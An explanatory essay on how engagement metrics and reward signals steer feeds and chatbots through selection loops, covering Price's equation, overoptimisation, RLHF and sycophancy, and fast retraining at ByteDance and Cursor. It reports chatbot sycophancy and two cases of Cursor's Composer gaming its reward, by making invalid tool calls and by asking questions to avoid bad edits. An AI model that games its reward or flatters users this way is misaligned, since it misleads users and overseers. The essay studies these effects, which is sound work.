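# How engagement metrics steer recommender systems and chatbots: the speed and strength of selection without a planner

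## How do feeds and chatbots come to be adjusted by their users' responses?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a collection too large to look through, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook, songs, products or news. On the big social platforms, it usually presents them as a feed, a ranked list generated each time the user opens the app. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies instead of selecting existing items. Companies adjust both kinds of product in much the same way, by counting what users do and keeping the changes that raise the count. These counts, which include clicks, watch time, reactions, ratings and return visits, are called engagement metrics.

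Much of the adjustment happens in selection loops, which repeatedly produce variants of something, score them on a metric, and keep or drop them based on their scores. Such a loop can change a product greatly without anyone having imagined the result. Following one video and one software update shows how this happens.

### A video on its way into a feed

Suppose a user opens a video app whose millions of videos include a new one in which two cooks quarrel over a recipe. The app has a fraction of a second to fill the screen, so a first stage that uses little computation collects a few hundred candidates. It draws them from recent uploads by channels the user follows, videos similar to ones the user finished, and videos watched by people with similar histories. The new video is included because the user once watched one of the cooks.

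Next comes the ranking model, which predicts how the user will respond to each candidate and so supplies the numbers that order the feed. It has learned to predict from records of past responses. For the quarrel it might give a 35% chance that the user watches to the end, a 4% chance of a comment and a 1% chance that the user presses "not interested". The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the products:

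$$\text{score}(u,i) = w_1\,p_1(u,i) + w_2\,p_2(u,i) + \dots + w_n\,p_n(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the $k$-th kind of response (or the expected amount, for minutes watched), and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that response. Unwelcome responses get negative weights. The system sorts the candidates by score, applies a few rules, such as a limit on videos from one channel, and displays the list.

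The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted response. In an invented example, finishing a video counts 1, a comment 10 and "not interested" −20. A video of a quarrel with a 35% chance of being finished, a 4% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a "not interested" scores 0.35 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.55. A plain cooking demonstration with chances of 40%, 1% and 0.5% scores 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.40, so it ranks lower. Cutting the weight on comments from 10 to 3 reverses the order, because the same predictions now give the quarrel 0.27 and the demonstration 0.33.

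### An update on its way into a chatbot

A chatbot update takes more steps than a feed update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that flattered users, describes the usual process. Developers start from a pre-trained base model, a network that has learned to continue text. They fine-tune it on good responses written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and reward signals rate the responses. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

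A reward signal is any score used to adjust a model during training. OpenAI says it uses such signals to measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed, except that they change the model that writes the answers rather than the order of finished items. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers have trained to predict a rating or a user's reaction. They then use its prediction in place of the actual rating or reaction.

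OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate for review. Offline evaluations test the candidate on fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. It also goes through safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch; at the time, these dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. Experts on the staff spend hours talking to the candidate in what the company calls "vibe checks". If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side responses, and their patterns of use. People then decide whether to launch it.

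### What an A/B test measures

An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their metrics. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, the groups should be alike in everything else, and a difference in the metric larger than chance would produce is evidence that the new version caused it. The usual way to report the result is as lift, the percentage by which the tested version's metric exceeds that of the version it is up against:

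$$\text{lift} = \frac{m_B - m_A}{m_A} \times 100\%$$

Suppose users of the old version send an average of 10.0 messages a week and users of the new one send 10.2, a 2% increase. People vary widely in how much they chat, so assume a standard deviation of 15 messages. With 1,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.67, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.067, and the same gap is three standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. A company with a very large number of users can therefore detect and act on improvements that nobody would notice by looking at the product.

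The experiment doesn't show why the count went up. The new version may be more useful or more flattering, or it may take longer to get to the point, so that users need an extra message to get their answer. The result also covers only the quantities the team chose to log, over the days the test ran. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of character chatbots at Meta.

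### Three loops

Users' responses feed into all this at three points, each of which has its own loop.

The first way is training on logged user responses. A chatbot's replies vary, reward signals score them, and training changes the model's parameters so that the kinds of reply that score well become more common. The signal can be very simple. One of the models that Nie and colleagues trained on user behaviour estimates the chance that a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. In a feed, developers usually train the ranking model for accuracy and not for engagement, so correctly predicting that a user will be bored counts as a success. Selection for engagement acts on the videos, when the weights applied to the model's predictions determine each video's place in the list. The system logs what the user does next, and developers train the next version of the ranking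 model on that log.

Launch decisions based on A/B tests form another loop. These tests compare whole versions of the product, which might differ in the weight given to comments, the sources of candidates, the chatbot's training or the position of a button. Teams score the versions by lift, usually along with other metrics and some human judgement. The winner becomes the default and the baseline for the next test. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, distinguishes a single choice among the options at hand, like trying ten keys in a lock, from cumulative selection, which repeatedly varies the best variants and selects again. He considers cumulative selection far more powerful, and product teams practise it when they start each test from the last winner.

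The remaining loop runs largely outside the company. The creators and publishers who supply a feed's material can see their own view counts. They vary titles, thumbnails, lengths, subjects and tone, then repeat the formats for which the feed brought them a large audience. They also copy one another, and some of those who do badly give up. Over time the material available to the feed comes to suit its ranking formula, even if nobody changes the formula. A chatbot that writes all its own replies mostly lacks this loop, although something like it could arise on services where users design and share characters for others to talk to.

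### What "blind" means

Much of the vocabulary for such processes goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge work by "blind variation and selective retention". He later applied the idea well beyond psychology. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) uses the example of gravel on a road, which collects along the edges even though no stone need have any tendency to move that way. Passing tyres knock the stones in all directions, and those that reach the edges stay there because the tyres no longer hit them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell's later writings put more emphasis on retention, because a useful trait must persist to remain useful. Feeds and chatbots retain traits through default settings and stored parameters.

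According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell never precisely defined "blind", giving examples and a few criteria instead. Campbell did not require the variations to be random, and Simonton, long the theory's most prominent advocate among psychologists, admits that he wrongly equated blind with random. Campbell later tried "unjustified" as a substitute, but it never caught on. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, gives the plainest definition: variation is blind when the process that produces the variants has no information about which of them selection will favour. By that definition, even a fully deterministic process can be blind. Heylighen also grants that a person working on a practical problem is usually not blind, because they have some expectation of what will work, though he traces that expectation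 back to earlier trial and error.

Product engineers clearly have such expectations, so they don't vary things blindly. Simonton treats sightedness as a matter of degree, $s = puv$, where $p$ is the initial probability that a person comes up with the idea, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much the person already knew about that usefulness, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer might propose larger thumbnails to raise clicks. If the idea comes readily ($p$ = 0.8), it works ($u$ = 1), and she was fairly confident that it would ($v$ = 0.7), its sightedness is 0.56. But if she knows nothing about how the change affects how late people stay up, then $v$ is zero for that outcome, and so is $s$. Simonton built the measure for ideas inside one person's head, so this use stretches it, but it shows that sightedness depends on which outcome is considered. A team can predict a change's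 effect on the metric quite well without knowing anything about its other effects.

Feeds and chatbots are shaped by blind selection, in the sense that nothing in the loop predicts or intends the side effects of what is kept. Cziko notes that the selectors can still be people with a purpose, such as breeders who pick plants for bigger tomatoes or cows for more milk. A breeder who selects cows for milk intends the extra milk but does not choose the other traits that come with it.

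Cziko classes backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network in proportion to its errors, as instruction rather than selection. He compares instruction to cutting a key from the marks that a lock leaves on a blank, because the environment shapes the object directly, with no population of variants to choose from. If he is right, part of the training loop is not selection. This objection has some force for a ranking model, which learns from its errors in this way, but much less for reinforcement learning on a chatbot, where the model writes different responses and the scores determine which kinds persist. I doubt that the label matters much for side effects. An error signal computed from clicks carries information about clicks, so training on it leaves other effects unchecked, just as a breeder's selection would.

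Reward models fit another of Campbell's ideas rather well. In their preface to *Evolution and Cognition*, Callebaut and Riedl (1997) single out his notion of vicarious selection, in which an animal's learning rules select its behaviour in place of natural selection. Natural selection has shaped what the animal feels as reward and punishment, so it can learn what is dangerous by being hurt, without dying. A reward model likewise scores responses in place of users, who never see them. Selection then takes much less effort, but any error in the reward model affects which behaviours training reinforces.

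### Selection, control and planning

A planner is a person or system that models the consequences of an option and chooses the option because of them. A loop has no planner for its side effects if nothing in it foresees them. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs the best it has found. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. Control does not require planning. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by correcting deviations, without any model of why the room should be warm. A chess program does plan, because it works through the consequences of many possible moves before making one.

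The loops that adjust a feed have features of both selection and control, in Demski's terms. They resemble selection because versions compete and the better-scoring ones stay, but they run on live users. Demski counts the multi-armed bandit problem as control. In it, a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing with real money, so every trial brings an actual gain or loss as well as information. An A/B test likewise has real effects on the people in it. Demski also associates selection with options whose quality does not depend on earlier choices. In a feed it often does, because creators adapt to what the last round favoured and viewers may acquire new habits. He does not claim a sharp boundary, though, and evolution, his clearest case of powerful selection, also happens live.

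Planning has to be for a particular outcome. In a very narrow sense, a ranking model supplies part of a planner, because it predicts the user's next response and the system picks items for the sake of that response. But a standard ranking model of the kind described above doesn't estimate how a year of watching cooks quarrel affects a viewer, or how a year of such videos affects cooking channels.

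People do plan the parts of this process that most influence the outcome. They choose the metric, set the weights in the ranking formula and among the reward signals, decide which tests a candidate must pass, and approve the launch. Nie and colleagues, for example, state that their goal was to increase the breadth and depth of users' engagement. An executive who raises the weight on comments because she wants more conversation has planned for more conversation. If someone shows her beforehand that arguments will multiply too, she has foreseen that effect and cannot excuse it by calling the loop blind.

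Still, careful people can miss a lot. A trait that no one measures may rise along with the metric. A week-long test will not show effects that take months to build up. Adjustments that did well separately may behave differently when combined, and many small approvals can add up to a change that no one ever considered as a single proposal. Effects on what creators make are even harder to test. When a platform tries a new ranking formula on a small share of its viewers, those viewers and everyone else draw on the same library of videos, made by people still working to the old formula. Creators have little reason to change what they make until the new formula launches, after the test has ended.

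## How can selection on a metric produce behaviour that nobody chose?

George Price, who worked in London on the mathematics of natural selection, found an equation for how far selection moves any trait, including those that merely come along when a breeder selects for milk. Its simplest form is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is the amount of a trait in each member of a population and $\bar z$ is the population average. Relative fitness, $w$, is the number of copies a member leaves in the next round divided by the average number. The covariance is the average of $(w-1)(z-\bar z)$, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In a chatbot loop the members are replies. If training keeps replies in proportion to how often users approve of them, $w$ is a reply's approval rate divided by the average approval rate.

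The equation holds whether or not anyone has noticed the trait. When a company picks a metric, it fixes $w$, and every trait of the replies that covaries with the metric then shifts. A trait can shift without causing higher scores, as long as it keeps appearing in the replies that get them.

*Price's equation made clear* points out that not every covariance describes selection. If flattery and thumbs-ups go together in a log, the model's behaviour doesn't change until training or a launch decision uses the thumbs-ups. According to *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, Price's equation is purely descriptive, and chance can inflate the covariance. The short form of the equation also assumes that copies match their originals. The full form adds a second term for traits that change during copying. That term can easily be large for a neural network, because training on flattering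 replies about poems may also change its replies about tax.

### Twenty rounds of flattery

Take an invented chatbot that flatters the user in 10% of its replies. Users give a thumbs-up to 6% of the flattering replies and 5% of the others, for an average of 5.1%. The company retrains the chatbot in rounds and keeps each kind of reply in proportion to its approval. Writing $p$ for the share of flattery, the Price equation gives the first round's change:

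$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(0.06-0.05)}{0.051} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.01}{0.051} \approx 0.018$$

Flattery goes from 10% to 11.8%. Odds make it easier to follow the later rounds. At the start there is one flattering reply for every nine others, and each round multiplies that ratio by 6/5, or 1.2:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.2^{\,t}$$

| Rounds | Share of flattering replies | Average approval |
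|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 22% | 5.22% |
| 10 | 41% | 5.41% |
| 20 | 81% | 5.81% |
| 30 | 96% | 5.96% |

Someone who watches only the approval rate sees it rise by less than 1% in each round. Over the twenty rounds, though, the share of the chatbot's replies that are flattering grows from 10% to 80%. Selection also changes traits that happen to go with flattery. If flattering replies average 120 words and the rest average 100, the average reply grows from 102 words to 116, even if length has no effect on how users rate replies.

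*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a similar loop, starting from image generators such as Midjourney, which offer several versions of a picture. Users pick the one they like and put it online, where it may enter the next model's training data. The paper proves that if users' choices follow a reward model, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward, even though no one has set up a training run for that purpose.

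In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also let users' tastes shift in response to what the model shows them. When the model trains only on outputs that users picked, an option with a small initial advantage eventually takes over completely, and which option that is depends on the starting point. Mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop leads to a single stable outcome instead. The invented chatbot behaves similarly even with fixed tastes. Flattery levels off at 51% if a tenth of each round's training data comes from the original mix of replies, and at 24% if a fifth does.

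### What breaks the simple model

Real training seldom uses only one score. Suppose the company also discards replies that fail an accuracy check, which 80% of flattering replies and 96% of the others pass. The check multiplies the odds of flattery by 80/96 each round. This cancels the factor of 1.2 from approval, so the share of flattering replies stays at 10%. If a laxer check passes 90% of flattering replies and still 96% of the others, the odds grow by a factor of 1.125 each round, and flattery reaches 54% after twenty rounds. To stop flattery from spreading, another score has to penalise it at least as strongly as approval favours it, so a score unrelated to flattery will not help.

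Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's. If training maximises reward minus $1/\beta$ times this divergence, the best possible result is

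$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The odds of flattery rise by a fixed factor and then stop. In the invented example, taking the logarithm of the approval rate as the reward makes $\beta = 10$ equivalent to ten rounds, so the share stops at 41%. But a company that treats each released model as the starting point for the next resets the penalty to zero every time. Then the penalty slows the drift without capping it.

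Selection slows as variation runs out. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, flattery gains about 4.5 percentage points a round when its share $p$ is near one half, but only 0.6 points when its share is 96%. If a chatbot never flatters, selection cannot make flattery more common. Feeds rarely run out of variation, because creators keep supplying new material.

As in an A/B test, noise matters most when numbers are small. Among 1,000 rated replies, about 100 flatter, and on average six of those get a thumbs-up. About 28% of the time, fewer than five get one by chance, and flattery will often look no better than other replies. With 100,000 rated replies, the one-point gap is about four standard errors, so a large user base makes selection reliable even for weak side effects.

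### How much selection a choice can supply

Choosing one of $K$ equally likely variants supplies at most $\log_2 K$ bits of selection. Picking the better of two versions in an A/B test supplies at most one bit, the best of four two bits, and the best of a thousand about ten. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same quantity in a proof to bound the divergence, but expresses it as a natural logarithm, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit assumes that the metric identifies the winner without error, so a noisy test supplies less.

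Best-of-N sampling generates $N$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The chatbot company Chai has tested it on its users. The standard bound on how far it moves the distribution of replies is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 4$ the formula gives 0.64 nats, or about 0.9 bits. That is less than the two bits for four fixed variants, because each prompt gets four fresh draws, and the best of them is often a reply the model might well have given anyway. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs. With $N = 4$ the true divergence for that model is 0.46 nats, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows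 without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is nearly right when each possible response is improbable, as is usual for long replies.

A small amount of selection can change behaviour a lot. Raising the share of flattering replies from 10% to 81% takes at least 2.0 bits of selection, and raising it to 100% takes 3.3. If a reward model always preferred flattering replies, best-of-4 sampling would raise their share to 34% ($1 - 0.9^4$). Best-of-16 would raise it to 81% in one step, the same share that the invented example reaches after twenty rounds. But actual reward models respond to many qualities at once, so most of the selection acts on qualities other than flattery.

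### When more selection makes things worse

Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. They credit many of the key ideas to Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy and to a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell, who also wrote about blind variation. In reward models, the problem is called overoptimisation, which happens when raising the predicted reward past some point lowers the true reward.

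Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to selection that pushes replies beyond the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep giving them higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping. Length can also mislead when it accompanies a good quality, such as informativeness, without producing it. A sufficiently capable model might even manipulate the score deliberately, but Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that. Noise alone would not produce the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real on average, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the score.

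Human ratings are expensive, so they used a stand-in. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, then selected responses by the smaller models' scores and recorded what the gold model made of the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N sampling it followed

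$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has disappeared by $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Beyond that, selection leaves the responses worse than no selection at all. They had fitted the curve on values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

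Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In these experiments, a divergence penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, so divergence in nats is a poor measure for comparing selection strength across methods.

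Some later methods drop the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices between responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but did not stop overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

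Aouad and colleagues developed a theory of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. It predicts that the true gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, D)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the permitted divergence. Once $D$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further divergence should bring no real gain. Doubling the maximum gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would therefore take about a trillion. They tested the prediction about $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57% for a straight line in $M$, although a plain logarithm did almost as well. The pattern also held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

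All of these experiments treat the gold score, or GPT-4's judgement, as the truth, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the gap between what people choose and what they intend. That is the only gap in the example of the invented chatbot. Its users do approve of flattery slightly more often, so the measurement of their approval is accurate. A better reward model would track their approval more closely and so select for flattery more efficiently.

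### From raters' choices to a sycophantic model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Sycophancy usually covers flattery as well as agreement at the expense of accuracy. They study a narrower form, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees. Training then changes that chance by

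$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the average over correcting replies and $Z$ is the average over all replies. This is the Price equation again, with $e^{\beta r}/Z$ as relative fitness. Putting in 0.06, 0.05 and 0.051 gives the 1.8 points of the invented example's first round. If the starting model is certain of the facts whatever the user believes, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance formula for best-of-N sampling.

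Gentle training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The reward model learns this difference from comparisons in which a rater sees one reply of each kind. If it can match the raters' preferences exactly, the difference equals the average log-odds with which raters favour agreement, so the strength of the preference in each pair matters as well as how many pairs favour agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. They favour agreement in most pairs and in 54% of choices overall, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average reward. Stronger training can reverse the effect again, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives increasing weight to the few replies with extremely high rewards.

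To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. Preference training therefore appears able to increase or reduce sycophancy, and its overall effect depends on which prompts users send. Because the replies were deliberately generated to endorse or correct the error, the 30–40% figure does not estimate how often a chatbot in use would meet such a gap.

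The mathematics for RLHF assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and no company has either. The best-of-N formula does not need the assumption about training. The experiments agree with the predicted direction of the effect, which is encouraging, but the formulas are a poor guide to its size in a deployed system.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts from the reward of each agreeing reply

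$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They have not tested this minimal version, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. If the detector is unreliable, training against it would reward replies that endorse the user's error in ways it misses.

Sycophancy may also depend on who rates the replies. Raters who hold a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it, and the person most likely to hold a user's misconception is that user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies. Thumbs-ups, and the heart reactions on which Meta has trained, come from those people. If the conjecture is right, training on such reactions should produce more sycophancy than training on independent raters' choices.

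## How often do the loops run, and how much does each round gain?

The invented chatbot in the previous section needed twenty rounds of retraining to go from 10% flattery to 81%. Twenty rounds would take less than two days at two hours a round and five years at three months a round, and real developers work at both speeds.

### Retraining within minutes

Recommender systems have the shortest intervals between rounds. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses in a recommendation product called BytePlus Recommend. Ordinary training processes logs in bulk after they accumulate. Monolith trains this way when engineers change the model's architecture, but once a model is live, it keeps learning from responses as they arrive. Software matches each click or like with a record of the data the system had when it showed the item. A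 training copy of the model learns from these matches, and the system then transfers the changes to the copy that serves users.

The serving copy usually takes up several terabytes, too much to replace every few minutes, so Monolith sends only what has changed. Parameters that describe particular users and items go out about once a minute. The neural network's shared weights change more slowly and go out once a day. If a user finishes a video of two cooks quarrelling, the model's description of that user and that video can change within minutes, but any change in how it treats quarrels in general may take until the next day. Some responses arrive much later, such as when a user buys a product days after seeing it. By then, clicks from the same session have already been shaping the model.

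Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates improve predictions, using a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the other two in instalments, updating the served version roughly every five hours, every hour or every half hour. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, which is 50% for guessing. The model averaged about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones. Most of the gain came from updating every five hours instead of not at all, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 percentage points.

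A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed a much larger difference. Continuous training beat bulk training by 14–18% in AUC on each of seven days. Monolith is good evidence of how fast a loop can run, but both results measure how well a model predicts clicks, not how far the feed moved towards whatever holds attention.

### Retraining a coding assistant every few hours

The software company Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, retrains those models on its users' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns zero. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

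$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the best policy is to suggest an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method works properly only on responses to the current version of the model, which is why Cursor has to release new versions so quickly. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, but rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 75, the new model would make 79 in the same situations, and they would accept about 25 and reject 54. Cursor gives these figures only for the whole training run, so any figure for the gain per round is a guess.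 If the run lasted a month and each round took two hours, a 28% rise would average about 0.07% a round.

Composer, another Cursor model, edits files and runs commands for the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle it collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs automated tests to catch serious regressions before release. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, though the number of rounds behind these gains is again unstated.

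The developers also found two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem came from tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. The developers at first threw away every example that contained an invalid call. An invalid call on a hard task therefore let Composer avoid a probable penalty, and it came to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

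The other case began with a useful behavior, asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. In Tab's simplified formula, a suggestion earns a positive expected reward once its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold for edits, and its editing rate would have dropped steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

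Jackson and colleagues argue that training on a live product makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for code, since users soon find out whether it works. Objections give much less protection when users enjoy the exploit, as many do with flattery. Short intervals do have one safety advantage, because training on responses to an outdated version of the model raises the risk of overoptimisation. A five-hour cycle keeps the data nearly up to date.

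Cursor's approach to training Tab was unusual when the company described it. Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers of language models trained on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid raters and released a new model every few months. Frequent rounds don't necessarily produce fast change. A two-hour round at Cursor probably changes any one habit far less than each round changed the invented chatbot's flattery.

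### A hundred thousand tests a year

A/B tests take longer than a retraining round because effects can vary with the day of the week. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, typically tested a change for a week on an average of about 20 million users (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018, *A/B Testing*). To make up for the wait, companies run many tests at once. Bing was already running over 200 at a time when *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) described its methods. Thirteen organisations that met at a summit in 2018 had together tested more than 100,000 variants in the previous year. Six years later, Microsoft alone ran 100,000 tests a year (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026, *Power Analysis is Essential*).

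Most of the ideas tested fail. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected estimates of the share that truly improve the chosen metric. They also calculated how many apparent improvements are false positives, which depends on a test's power, meaning the probability that it detects a real improvement of the size the company cares about.

| Company or product | Ideas that succeed | False winners at 80% power | False winners at 20% power |
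|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The companies count successes in different ways, so the rates are approximate. The gains from successful changes are also small. Kohavi, who has helped run experiments at several large companies, wrote with co-authors in 2026 that typical lifts are under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Bing, lifts seldom exceeded 0.3%.

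Airbnb's search team gives the clearest picture of a whole programme. It ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total, an average of 0.3% per success. This fits the table rather well, since 8% of 250 is 20 successes, and 20 times 0.3% is 6%. The team had a success about every four weeks.

A product can change much more than its metric does. In the eighteen months it took the invented chatbot's approval to rise by 6%, its share of flattering replies quadrupled.

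### A few ideas supply most of the gain

The gains are also more uneven than averages show. Azevedo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 1,505 Bing experiments and found extremely fat tails, meaning that very large effects are far more common than under a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, effects at least four standard deviations above average are about 700 times rarer than effects at least two above. In their model, the chance of an effect larger than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\nu}$ for large $x$, with $\nu$ between 1 and 2. If $\nu$ is 1.5, an effect twice as large is only about 2.8 times rarer.

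In the published version of this work, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the best 2% of ideas supplied 74.8% of the gains, according to the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*. People at the company didn't necessarily predict which ideas those would be. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a relatively small change to a feature that led to many millions of dollars in revenue.

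If a handful of launches produce most of the gain, their side effects matter far more than the average side effect. A company could confirm that its typical change is harmless and still miss harm from the few that shaped the product. The drift would also come in jumps, separated by many tests that change little.

Azevedo and colleagues conclude that a company whose test results have such fat tails should test more ideas on fewer users each, because a small test is enough to find a huge success. They calculate that Bing could run 20% more experiments by dropping the evaluations it used to decide which ideas to test. This may well be good advice for profit, but dropping the evaluations would also remove one of the points at which someone considers an idea before users are exposed to it, so the loop would rely less on human foresight.

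### False winners and inflated lifts

The false winners in the table follow from simple counting. Take 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 have no effect. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the good ones. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 2.5% of the useless ones look like improvements by chance, which makes 22.5 false winners. They are 22% of the 102.5 winners. In general,

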